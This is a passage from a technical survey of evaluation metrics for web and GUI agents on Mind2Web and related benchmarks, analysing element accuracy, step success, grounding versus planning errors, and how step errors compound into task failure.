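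$$\max(0,\; e+o-1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(e,\, o)$$

With $e$ = 60% and $o$ = 80%, step success can be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Papers rarely publish $o$, and operation F1 can replace it only in the upper bound. F1 gives partial credit, so average F1 is at least as high as $o$ and can make the lower bound too high. In the restaurant example, element accuracy is 75% and F1 is 71%, so using F1 would put step success at 46% or more. Exact operation accuracy is 50%, which gives the correct lower bound of 25%, equal to the actual step success.

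Multiplying element accuracy by operation F1 doesn't give step success. For GPT-4V on the Cross-Domain split, Zheng and colleagues report element accuracy of 42.4% and F1 of 69.3%. Their product is 29.4%, but step success was 36.8%. The product is too low because the element and the operation tend to be right together. An agent that finds a text field usually types, and one that finds a button usually clicks. Refusals have the same effect, because an answer of "none" scores zero on both parts. In Deng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the same split, the operation was exactly right on 71% of the steps where the model found the element. F1 was only 46.5% overall, so the operation was exactly right on at most 32% of the other steps.

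The ratio $s/e$ avoids these problems because it gives $q$ from two scores that most papers publish. It also excludes steps where the shortlist lacked the right element, since those count as failures in both $e$ and $s$.

### Two reversals on new domains

The two best-known results on Mind2Web each contain a reversal on the Cross-Domain split. In each pair below, the first model had only instructions and examples in its prompt, while the second was fine-tuned (trained further) on Mind2Web's recordings.

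| Source | Model | Element accuracy | Step success | $s/e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4V (prompted) | 42.4% | 36.8% | 0.87 |
| Zheng and colleagues | FLAN-T5-XL (fine-tuned) | 41.4% | 38.9% | 0.94 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 (prompted) | 37.1% | 26.4% | 0.71 |
| Deng and colleagues | Flan-T5-base (fine-tuned) | 33.9% | 31.6% | 0.93 |

GPT-4V's element accuracy was 2.4% higher than FLAN-T5-XL's in relative terms, but FLAN-T5-XL's ratio of step success to element accuracy was 8% higher, so it had the higher step success. In the other pair, GPT-4's element accuracy was 9% higher, but Flan-T5-base's ratio was 31% higher, which also reversed the order. Of every 100 elements that each model identified correctly, GPT-4 got the operation wrong on 29 and Flan-T5-base on 7.

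An obvious explanation is that the fine-tuned models had learned this dataset's conventions for operations, such as how it records menu choices. The Flan-T5 models were trained on operation labels from 1,009 tasks. GPT-4 had three worked examples in its prompt, with the answers being a selection, a "none" and a click. None of these answers was a typing action, though the prompt's lists of earlier actions included some.

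Results from the three sizes of Flan-T5 support this reading. Across all sizes and splits, their element accuracy ranged from 32% to 55%, but their ratio of step success to element accuracy stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. The smallest model was much worse at finding elements but almost as good at choosing the operation once it had found one, as one would expect if the operations follow simple conventions that even a small model can learn.

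### Other reasons for a low ratio

Badly formatted answers can also lower the ratio. Fan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model, and GUI-R1-3B, the same model after it was trained with reinforcement learning to operate apps and websites. With the same prompts, the ratio on the three Mind2Web splits was 0.48 to 0.61 for the original model and 0.77 to 0.84 for the trained one.

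On six other test sets, the scoring program couldn't extract an action from between 17% and 43% of the original model's answers, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the prompt or used the wrong quotation marks. The program could still extract coordinates from many of these answers, so they can get credit for the element but none for the operation. For GUI-R1-3B, it failed to extract an action from one answer in 9,431. Fan and colleagues don't report these counts for Mind2Web, but the same prompts probably caused the same errors there.

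The original model's ratio also rose without any training, from 0.59 to 0.76 on the Cross-Task split, when Bel, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, chose among nine of the model's own answers. The model could often produce the right operation but hadn't done so in its default answer. So a model can have a low ratio even if it has learned the dataset's conventions.

The software around the model also matters. *Co-EPG* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for GPT-4V combined with OmniParser, a program that finds and labels the elements in a screenshot. The ratios on the three splits are 0.93, 0.89 and 0.92, compared with 0.87, 0.85 and 0.87 for GPT-4V in Zheng and colleagues' agent. With OmniParser, GPT-4V's ratios are close to those of the fine-tuned models.

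Results for other prompted models vary in the same way. GPT-4's Cross-Domain ratio was 0.71 in Deng and colleagues' test and 0.84 in Zheng and colleagues', and GPT-3.5's was 0.86 and 0.96. Zheng and colleagues tested both models on only 30 tasks per split, so part of the difference is chance, but a fixed weakness of prompted models would not explain it.

Element accuracy and step success can rank even two prompted models differently. On the Cross-Task split, CogAgent, which answers with coordinates, had higher element accuracy than Gemini Pro Vision (22.4% to 21.5%) but lower step success (17.6% to 19.6%). The order also reversed between the two metrics on the Cross-Website split.

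An agent's ratio also depends on which elements it finds. In Wang and colleagues' always-click test on the Cross-Task split, the agent with Claude had 46.7% element accuracy and 35.7% step success, so 76% of the elements it found were on click steps, although clicks make up 83.5% of all steps. It found the right element on about 43% of click steps and two thirds of the other steps, perhaps because a page has fewer text fields and menus than links and buttons. An agent can get the operation wrong in more ways when it types or selects than when it clicks. Getting better at finding text fields can therefore raise its element accuracy and lower its ratio, with no change in how well it performs each kind of operation.

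Finally, some of the "missed" operations may have been valid. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-Libra* that several actions can advance a task, while the grader checks only the one that the human demonstrated. Clicking a menu to open it could be one such action. A fine-tuned model has learned to imitate the recordings, so this strictness lowers its score less. The ratio measures agreement with the recording, and we can't tell from the published tables how many disagreements would have mattered on a live site.

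Fine-tuning on the dataset is thus associated with a high ratio of step success to element accuracy, and the steady figures for Flan-T5 suggest that fine-tuning teaches the dataset's conventions. But the low ratios of prompted models have several causes, and some, such as formatting errors, are much easier to fix than poor judgment about what to do on a page.

### Which reversals exceed chance

A reversal is real only if one agent is better at finding elements and the other is better at completing steps. The measured gap on each metric has sampling error, because a different set of test tasks would have given different scores.

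Deng and colleagues ran Flan-T5 five times with different random groupings of the answer options, and the standard deviation of step success was between 0.2 and 0.8 points. This suggests the grouping has little effect, but it doesn't measure sampling error, because all five runs used the same tasks. The spread between training runs doesn't measure sampling error either. In *Why Generate a Click?*, three training runs of the smaller agent with classifiers scored 46.9%, 47.9% and 48.0% on the same Cross-Task steps.

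Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per split. They also reported how the other models did on those tasks, which gives a better idea of the error.

| Model | Cross-Task, all / 50 tasks | Cross-Website, all / 50 tasks | Cross-Domain, all / 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 41.0% / 43.3% | 29.5% / 25.3% | 31.6% / 28.1% |
| Flan-T5-large | 50.3% / 48.1% | 35.3% / 30.8% | 37.3% / 27.6% |
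| Flan-T5-XL | 52.0% / 47.9% | 38.9% / 33.3% | 39.6% / 34.6% |
| GPT-4 | – / 36.2% | – / 30.1% | – / 26.4% |

For the Flan-T5 models, the score on 50 tasks differs from the full score by 5.0 points on average (root mean square). The gap between two models is more stable, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores, but it still shifts by 3.8 points on average. These are rough estimates, since the nine comparisons come from only three samples of tasks. Two pairs of Flan-T5 models change places on the samples, although Deng and colleagues write that the relative performance of the methods stays the same. On Cross-Domain, the large model leads the base model by 5.7 points on the full set but trails it by 0.5 on the sample.

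On the same 50 tasks as GPT-4, Flan-T5-base had a step success of 28.1% rather than 31.6%, which reduces its lead over GPT-4 from 5.2 points to 1.7. The error is almost four points, so either model could be better on step success, and the reversal is not established. Deng and colleagues don't report Flan-T5-base's element accuracy on these tasks. If its ratio of step success to element accuracy was still 0.93, its element accuracy was about 30%, and GPT-4's lead on that measure was closer to seven points than three.

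The difference in ratio is much harder to explain by chance. GPT-4 found the right element on about 110 of roughly 300 steps (fifty tasks of about six steps each). If those steps were independent, its ratio of 0.71 would have a standard error of 0.04. The true standard error is larger because steps within a task tend to succeed or fail together, but even if it were twice as large, the ratio would still be well below 0.93. The difference could still come from the particular fifty tasks, since the 0.93 was measured on the full split.

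Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the larger test that produced the reversal between GPT-4V and FLAN-T5-XL gives a clearer result. It covered all 694 Cross-Domain tasks, which would reduce the 3.8-point error to about 1.0. GPT-4V's 1.0-point lead in element accuracy is no larger than that error, but FLAN-T5-XL's 2.1-point lead in step success is about twice the error and therefore probably real. The ratio of step success to element accuracy was 0.87 for GPT-4V and 0.94 for FLAN-T5-XL, a difference of about seven standard errors if steps are independent. The safest reading is that the two models were about equally good at finding elements on new domains and that the fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL completed more steps.

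Small samples can create or hide such reversals. Zheng and colleagues also ran GPT-4V with the same method on 30 Cross-Domain tasks, and its step success was 42.0% instead of 36.8%. Comparing 42.0% with FLAN-T5-XL's 38.9% on the full split would have shown no reversal. The reversals between CogAgent and Gemini Pro Vision are also within the margin of error, with gaps of at most 2.0 points on 177 and 142 tasks.

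A better way to measure the error is to resample the tasks, as Fan and colleagues do. They repeatedly draw tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap between two methods on each draw. A gap counts as significant if the middle 95% of these results excludes zero. Both methods are scored on the same tasks in each draw, so the comparison accounts for some tasks being harder than others. The test can detect small gaps when the methods are similar. With candidate actions from the large model Qwen3-VL-235B, it found a significant gap between Bel, at 60.9% step success averaged over the three splits, and another method at 59.8%.

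### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mano Technical Report* (2025), *GUICrafter* (2026) and other papers still report all three step measures on Mind2Web. The table gives the ratio for some recent agents.

| Agent | Source | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AgentTrek-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
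| AGUVIS-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Co-EPG-Web-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned | *Why Generate a Click?* | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | *Why Generate a Click?* | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GUI-R1-7B | Fan and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GUI-R1-3B | Fan and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prompted | Fan and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

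The first four are models trained to operate websites. Their ratios are about the same as Flan-T5's in 2023, but their element accuracy is higher, between 56% and 66%. Because their ratios are so close together, element accuracy mostly decides their order on step success. At around 60% element accuracy, an agent that leads another by more than four points will also lead on step success, even if it has the lowest ratio of the four (0.89) and the other has the highest (0.95). *Mano Technical Report* describes the same pattern for its own agent, which had substantially higher step success than earlier agents because it located elements better, while its accuracy on types of operation was comparable to theirs.

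Reversals between these trained agents do occur, but they are small, and none is larger than one would expect from chance. On the Cross-Website split, AGUVIS-7B has higher element accuracy than Explorer-7B (60.7% vs. 60.5%) but lower step success (54.6% vs. 56.7%). On Cross-Task, Co-EPG-Web-3B, the smaller of Zhao and colleagues' two models, leads Explorer-7B by 1.2 points on element accuracy but trails by 0.1 on step success. In *Why Generate a Click?*, adding classifiers to the 8B model raised its Cross-Task element accuracy from 54.3% to 54.7% but lowered its step success from 49.3% to 49.2%.

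The two fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models have lower ratios on new domains. For the 4B model, step success on clicks was 48.5% on both the Cross-Task and Cross-Domain splits, but on typing it fell from 36.1% to 22.6%. Typing was also slightly more common on Cross-Domain. The drop in typing success suggests that the model's ability to choose what text to enter carried over less well than its ability to choose where to click. But *Why Generate a Click?* doesn't report element accuracy for each operation, so part of the drop may come from text fields that the model failed to find.

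The general-purpose model's results show much clearer reversals. Fan and colleagues took one default answer and eight random samples from Qwen2.5-VL-3B at each step and compared ways of choosing among them. One used GUI-Actor's verifier, a model trained to judge whether a click lands in the right place. Two others used ICM-r2, a model trained to criticize proposed actions, each with a different rule. The override rule replaces the default answer only if that answer scores poorly and another candidate scores better by a set margin. GAIA's rule takes the most confident candidate that ICM-r2 judges correct, or the default answer if there is none.

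| How the action is chosen | Element accuracy (Cross-Task / Cross-Website / Cross-Domain) | Step success (Cross-Task / Cross-Website / Cross-Domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | 34.2% / 34.7% / 34.6% | 20.1% / 16.7% / 21.1% |
| GUI-Actor's verifier | 32.7% / 32.3% / 33.1% | 27.1% / 24.9% / 27.9% |
| ICM-r2, override rule | 39.3% / 37.4% / 38.2% | 32.6% / 28.3% / 31.4% |
| ICM-r2, GAIA's rule | 40.7% / 39.3% / 39.7% | 28.7% / 25.0% / 28.8% |

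On all three splits, the verifier lowered element accuracy by about two points but raised step success by about seven, probably by replacing unreadable default answers with proper clicks. The two metrics also rank the two rules for ICM-r2 in opposite orders. On every split, GAIA's rule is ahead by 1.4 to 1.9 points on element accuracy but behind by 2.6 to 3.9 on step success. A likely reason is that GAIA's rule falls back on the default answer more often.

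Fan and colleagues don't report significance tests for these two comparisons. The rough estimate from Flan-T5 puts the error of a gap over all 1,013 tasks at about 0.8 points, so the differences in step success are well beyond chance. The element gaps are about 1.6 points each, or about twice the error, and go in the same direction on all three splits. These reversals are the best supported among the recent results, but they come from a single model whose main problem was probably the format of its answers.

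Ratios from different papers are comparable only if the papers score operations by the same rule. On Mind2Web, Fan and colleagues require the text to match apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces. On their six other test sets, typed text counts as right if its F1 is at least 0.5, and step success ignores the name of the action. When Fan and colleagues also required the right action name, Bel's average gain for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on those six sets rose from 12.1 to 15.9 points.

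Some papers report no operation scores. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) reports only element accuracy on Mind2Web, arguing that operation scores are "orthogonal to grounding comparisons". That is reasonable for comparing how well models locate elements. But the paper also calls its best 3-billion-parameter model, at 48.1%, competitive with larger ones, and element accuracy alone doesn't show that the model would be competitive as a whole agent. With the ratios in the table of recent agents, an element accuracy of 48.1% could mean a step success of anywhere from 23% to 46%.

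## Telling a wrong plan from a wrong target

In the restaurant example, the agent clicked the 7:30 button when the human had clicked 7:00. If the agent planned to click 7:30, it made a planning error, meaning it chose the wrong action. If it planned to click 7:00 but selected the wrong button, it made a grounding error, meaning it failed to match the right action to the right element on the page. Both errors count as failures in element accuracy and step success, so these metrics can't distinguish them. The distinction matters for improving the agent, because a better model for locating elements won't help if the agent plans to click the wrong time. To tell the two errors apart, researchers need a record of what the agent planned to do.

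### People in place of the grounding step

The agent built by Zheng and colleagues leaves such a record, because GPT-4V describes its next action in words before anything selects an element. They compared four ways of finding the element from that description. In the first, GPT-4V also stated the element's type and text, and a program searched the page's code for a match. In the second, GPT-4V chose from the ranker's 50 candidates, presented as text in groups of 17. In the third, the screenshot showed a labeled box around each candidate, and GPT-4V answered with a label. In the fourth, which Zheng and colleagues call oracle grounding, human annotators read the description and identified the action it described. The table gives step success on 30 tasks per split.

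| How the agent's target was located | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by type and text | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Labels on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Text choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human annotators | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

When people did the grounding, step success was 20 to 32 points higher than with text choices, the best automatic method. On the Cross-Task split, the share of failed steps fell from 60.9% to 38.1%, so the plan had been usable in more than a third of the failures. In most of the remaining failures, GPT-4V described an element outside the acceptable set. Its element accuracy was only 66.4% even with human grounding.

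The gap probably overstates how badly GPT-4V matched descriptions to elements. With text choices, it could pick only from the shortlist, which in Deng and colleagues' test lacked the right element on 11 to 15% of steps. If the shortlist missed the target equally often on well-planned steps, those misses alone would explain 7 to 10 points of the gap, which a better ranker could close without any change to GPT-4V. People can also fill in what a vague description leaves out, for example by guessing which of two similar buttons it refers to.

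To see why the screenshot labels did so poorly, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 steps where GPT-4V described the right action but gave the wrong label. In 54 of them, the element it described had no box or label, and GPT-4V invented an answer when it should have replied "NA". In the other 46, it found the right box but linked it to the wrong label.

A reply of "NA" would also have failed the step in those 54 cases, so stopping the model from inventing labels would not have raised step success. On a live site, however, an "NA" reply could prompt the agent to scroll or look again.

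### A score for each stage

Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, rebuilt the same agent so that they could grade its stages separately. They tested six models on 90 Mind2Web tasks with 490 actions in total. The agent divides each page into four or five sections and works on each one without knowing what it found in the others:

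1. The model names up to five relevant elements in the section. The candidate score is the share of steps on which the right element is among them.
2. The model decides what to do next in that section, if anything. The planning score is the share of steps on which it means to act on the right element.
3. The model converts its decision into an element, an operation and a value, or answers "none". The grounding score requires all three parts to match the recording.
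4. The agent settles on one of the actions that its sections have proposed. The original rule takes the first proposal. Röder and colleagues also tried having a language model compare the proposals and choose.

The paper defines the candidate score slightly differently, as the share of steps on which the candidates shown to the agent include the right element. But the score varies between models that use the same ranker, so it must depend on what each model names.

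Röder and colleagues ran each model with a plain screenshot, with red boxes around the candidates, and with the candidates listed as text. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of the six models.

| What GPT-4o received | Candidates | Planning | Grounding | Final result, first proposal | Final result, model selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | 74.44% | 70.17% | 62.87% | 48.78% | 54.29% |
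| Screenshot with red boxes | 78.29% | 75.04% | 67.54% | 44.08% | 53.27% |
| Screenshot and text list | 83.79% | 72.83% | 69.59% | 31.84% | 51.02% |

The text list gave the best grounding but the worst final result. Röder and colleagues graded planning and grounding only on the section that contained the right element, so their scores don't count needless actions proposed in other sections. With a plain screenshot, the model could describe an element that wasn't a candidate, and the grounding stage would return "none". The text list led the model to pick the best fit in each section, even where no action was needed. GPT-4o proposed an action in an average of 3.29 of five sections with the list, compared with 1.93 of four without it. All six models together averaged 3.91 of five with the list.

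Taking the first proposal then often meant taking an unnecessary one from an earlier section. Dividing the final result by the grounding score shows how often a correctly grounded action made it into the final result. This share was 78% with a plain screenshot but only 46% with the text list. The model selector raised these shares to 86% and 73%, which left the final results only 3.3 points apart, or 16 steps out of 490. That difference could easily be due to chance.

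More proposals also made selection harder. As the selector, GPT-4o chose correctly 75.2% of the time between two proposals and 52.8% among four.

The other models show a similar but weaker pattern. The text list improved grounding for all six and lowered the first-proposal result for five. With the selector, three models did better with the list and three did worse. So the list isn't bad for an agent, as long as a later step can reject the extra actions.

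Part of the grounding gain may come from how Röder and colleagues divided the page. They used five sections with the text list but four without it, and smaller sections contain fewer elements that the model could confuse. In a pilot with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the Cross-Website split, grounding on four sections was 46.2% with the list and 46.7% without it. On five sections, it was 54.5% with the list and 49.4% without it.

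The planning scores are also less certain than they look. Without the text list, a small classifier judged whether the model's description matched the right element, and it was correct on 86% of test pairs. With the list, Röder and colleagues could also compare the chosen letter directly. For the same GPT-4o answers, they report a planning score of 79.7% using the classifier and 72.83% using the letters. If the classifier overestimated the plain-screenshot score by the same amount, the true planning score there was about 63%, almost identical to the grounding score. The apparent seven-point loss between planning and grounding may therefore not exist.

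Much of this uncertainty comes from pages with several similar elements. When a page has several "booking" buttons with identical code, a description such as "click the booking button" fits them all, so it doesn't show whether the model planned to click the right one.

Röder and colleagues name planning and final selection as the main bottlenecks, while Zheng and colleagues blame grounding. The two results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues count everything between the description and the final element as grounding, including gaps in the shortlist and the choice among groups of candidates. When Röder and colleagues sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors by hand, about half were reasonable alternatives to the recorded action. Another 21.5% were reasoning errors, and 20.3% were mix-ups between similar elements.

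### When an agent does something other than it intended

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, so the reasoning and the action can be checked separately. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for phone agents. A second model inferred the action implied by the agent's reasoning, and a program compared both that action and the action the agent took with the recorded action.

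| | Action matches the recording | Action does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning implies the recorded action** | Both right | Execution gap |
| **Reasoning implies another action** | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Reasoning accuracy is the share of steps in the top row, and action accuracy is the share in the left column. Both include the steps where everything was right, so

$$\text{reasoning accuracy} - \text{action accuracy} = \text{execution gap} - \text{reasoning gap}$$

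An agent with 70% on both accuracies might have no gaps, or it might have an execution gap and a reasoning gap of 10% each. In the second case, one in seven of its correct actions would come after reasoning that pointed to a different action, so a correct click doesn't prove that the plan was correct.

Reasoning accuracy was higher than action accuracy in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset that Dong and colleagues tested, so correct reasoning with a wrong action was usually more common than wrong reasoning with a correct action. Larger models had smaller gaps, but even the 72-billion-parameter versions of the agent UI-TARS had an execution gap of more than 10% of steps. These figures depend on the model that interprets the reasoning. That model also receives the screen as input, so it may sometimes infer the right action from the screen, and the agent's reasoning is then counted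 as correct even though the agent never stated that plan.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) defines an "element accuracy rate" as the share of an agent's steps on which the action it performed matches the action it had planned. Despite the name, this has little to do with Mind2Web's element accuracy, because the human recording isn't part of the comparison. In the paper's example, a user asks to see all smartphones, and the agent plans to click "About Us" and then does so. The step counts as a match, although the human clicked "Products".

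The measure was used to compare two agents, both running on GPT-4o-mini, on 812 WebArena tasks. One chooses its actions step by step, and the other writes a plan for the whole task before it starts.

| Agent | Action matches its own intention | Human's steps fulfilled | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in advance | 89.89% | 58% | 36.29% |
| Decides step by step | 82.45% | 82% | 38.41% |

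The agent that more often did what it intended completed far fewer of the human's steps. Shahnovsky and Dror found that its plans left out necessary actions and added useless ones. The intention measure mostly detects mechanical failures, such as when an agent writes "scroll [direction=down]" but the software accepts only "scroll [down]", so nothing happens. The task completion figures of 36% and 38% need some caution, because the paper's success rates for individual websites are all 13% or lower and cannot average to those figures.

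Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, likewise treat agreement between plan and action as separate from correctness, since an agent can carry out a bad plan faithfully. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to operate phones and computers. In one experiment, training the model to prefer the recorded action whenever its own was wrong lowered the agreement between plan and action from 83.71% to 80.04% on one set of recorded phone tasks. But its success rate on AndroidWorld, a test in which agents complete tasks in real apps, rose from 60.34% to 61.21%, or one more task out of 116.

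The full method applies this correction only when the plan was right and the action didn't follow it, and it doesn't penalize the plan for the failed action. It raised agreement to 89.74% and AndroidWorld success to 68.97%. The gain suggests that some of the original model's failures came from good plans badly carried out.

### Which faults dominate in newer agents

As grounding improves, planning errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) paired Zheng and colleagues' agent with UGround, a model trained to find elements on screenshots. Planning errors then became the main cause of failure on every benchmark in its error analysis. Planning can cause most errors even in a test designed to measure grounding alone. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) attributed 55.5% of the errors it examined on ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks models to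 locate elements in screenshots, to planning. In these cases, either the instruction required reasoning that the locating model hadn't received, or the planning model, o4-mini, described the wrong target.

*DSAgentBench* (2026) found the same shift across models of different strength on desktop data-science tasks. Grounding errors caused 97 to 98% of the open-source agents' failures and most of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better at grounding, and their failures included more mistakes in reasoning, code and terminal use.

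Yet grounding errors remain common on web pages. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, which worked from screenshots. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, grounding errors had the highest rate of any error type, at 70.0%. On OSWorld, which consists largely of desktop tasks, their rate was 27.5%, while errors in understanding the task or choosing the next step had a rate of 82.6%. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many small, closely packed targets on web pages.

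These rates don't add up to 100% because one run can have several labels, and the web figure comes from only 50 tasks. However, the definition of a grounding error is strict, since the labeling model could apply that label only if the agent's reasoning included the right target.

*AgentVQA* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It classed 78% of the wrong answers it analyzed from that model on web-agent questions as grounding errors. Because this is a share of the errors, a model that rarely fails could have the same percentage.

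A test with ready-made plans also seems to support this, but it measures something broader. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave GPT-5-nano a plan based on human annotations for each of 104 tasks on live websites. The agent still completed only 36.4% of them, and the researchers conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. But the plans had about three subgoals per task, which took the agent about seven actions to carry out, so it still had to decide what to do at each step. "Execution" here therefore includes much of what Zheng and colleagues would call planning.

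The answer format also made a large difference in their experiment. When the model had to write out the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of the actions available on the page. Aghzal and colleagues found that an uncertain model tended to pick an arbitrary item, so the list didn't necessarily make it better at finding the right element.

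The evidence from 2026 suggests that agents working from screenshots still often miss their targets on crowded web pages, while the stronger models' failures on desktop tasks come more from poor decisions. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, but the trend in *DSAgentBench* suggests that planning errors would account for a larger share of their failures.

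## Task success: how correct steps add up to finished tasks

Under offline task success, one wrong step fails the whole task, whether the cause is a bad plan or a missed target. If steps succeeded or failed independently, an agent that gets half its steps right would finish almost no tasks of ordinary length. The agents tested on Mind2Web finish few tasks, but at least five times as many as multiplying step success rates predicts, because some tasks are short or easy and errors cluster in the others. Depending on how errors are spread across tasks, an agent with higher step success can also finish fewer tasks than one with lower step success.

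### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happens on the other steps. Its chance of getting all $n$ steps of a task right is

$$S = p^n$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out the assumptions: step accuracy stays constant through the task, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. They also turn the formula around to find the task length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

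$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent's chance of finishing a task falls to 50% between six and seven steps if its step success is 90%, and at about 69 steps if it is 99%. The same improvement in step success therefore adds many more percentage points to task success when step success is already high. Going from 50% to 55% raises success on seven-step tasks from 0.8% to 1.5%, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 48% to 70%.

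Flan-T5-XL, the best of the 2023 models by step success, got 52.0% of steps right on the Cross-Task split. Mind2Web's tasks average 7.3 actions. With $n$ = 7, the formula predicts that the model would finish 1.0% of tasks, but Deng and colleagues measured 5.2%. The table shows the same comparison for all three model sizes.

| Model | Cross-Task, predicted / measured | Cross-Website, predicted / measured | Cross-Domain, predicted / measured |
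|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.2% / 4.0% | 0.02% / 1.7% | 0.03% / 1.6% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8% / 7.1% | 0.07% / 1.1% | 0.1% / 2.7% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 1.0% / 5.2% | 0.1% / 5.1% | 0.2% / 2.9% |

### Why the prediction is too low

When tasks differ in length, short ones raise the average success rate more than long ones lower it. If half the tasks had three steps and half had eleven, the average length would still be seven steps. With 52% step success, an agent would finish 14.1% of the short tasks and 0.1% of the long ones, or 7.1% overall. Mind2Web's task lengths probably vary less than this, but one of Deng and colleagues' sample tasks takes 14 actions.

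Uneven difficulty has the same effect. If every task had seven steps, and the agent got 72% of steps right on half the tasks and 32% on the other half, its step success would still be 52%, but it would finish 5.0% of the tasks, almost exactly Flan-T5-XL's rate. We can't tell from the published averages how much of the gap comes from length and how much from difficulty, since either could explain it alone.

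In this test, one mistake can't lead to another, because the agent always works from the human's page and history. Any clustering of errors must come from what the steps have in common, such as the website, the wording of the task and often the page itself. A confusing date picker, for example, could cause several errors in a row.

A version of the formula holds without independence:

$$S = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

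Here $c_t$ is the agent's chance of getting step $t$ right, given that it got every earlier step right. For a task success of 5.2% over seven steps, the geometric mean of these factors must be about 66%, well above the 52% success rate across all steps. Tasks that an agent starts well tend to be easier, so it also does better on their later steps.

### Same steps, different tasks

In an invented example, two agents each attempt ten tasks of five steps and get 40 of the 50 steps right. Agent A makes one error in every task, while Agent B makes all ten of its errors in two tasks.

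| | Steps right | Step success | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 5 in every task | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| Agent B | 5 of 5 in eight tasks, 0 of 5 in two | 80% | 8 of 10 |
| Independent errors (expected) | – | 80% | 3.3 of 10 |

These are the two extremes. If all tasks have $n$ steps, then

$$\max(0,\; 1 - n(1-p)) \;\le\; S \;\le\; p$$

The lower limit on task success assumes that each failed task has only one error, and the upper limit assumes that all the errors fall in tasks where every step fails. On seven-step tasks, step success must exceed about 86% to guarantee that the agent finishes any task. At 95% step success, the agent finishes at least 65% of tasks.

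An agent with lower step success than agent A can still finish more tasks. If it gets only 30 of the 50 steps right but all its errors fall in four tasks, it finishes the other six, while agent A finishes none. It is the better agent for someone who wants to hand over a task and walk away. Someone who checks every step might still prefer agent A, which needs only one correction per task.

In Deng and colleagues' results on the Cross-Task split, Flan-T5-large had lower step success than Flan-T5-XL (50.3% to 52.0%) but higher task success (7.1% to 5.2%). Those task success rates correspond to 18 and 13 finished tasks out of 252.

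A difference of five tasks is too small to establish that one model is better. Only tasks that one model finished and the other didn't can separate the two. The evidence would be strongest if Flan-T5-large finished all 13 tasks that XL finished and five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to go to either model, and all five would go to the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If XL finished one task that Flan-T5-large missed, the split would be six to one, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 12.5%.

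The step scores are no more reliable. XL's lead is about 1.7 points, the same size as the estimated error for gaps on 252 tasks, down from the 3.8 points estimated earlier for 50 tasks. On the other two splits, XL was ahead on both measures. On Cross-Website, it finished nine tasks and the large model finished two, a bigger gap than on Cross-Task, where the large model finished more.

Task success on these recordings is therefore a poor way to rank models that finish only a few percent of tasks. It also magnifies labeling problems, because a whole task fails if even one valid action is scored as wrong against the recording. ScribeAgent's task score was zero.

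### What the recorded history hides

In the restaurant example, the agent's last click earned full credit even though it had chosen the wrong time. On a live site, an agent has to work with the results of its earlier actions. Testing with the recorded history doesn't show how the agent behaves after a mistake or whether it can correct it.

Sinha and colleagues used a simple arithmetic task to measure how models' accuracy changes over a long task. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

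To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, which a Mind2Web agent always gets, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at that turn fell, even for larger models. They call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a history full of them.

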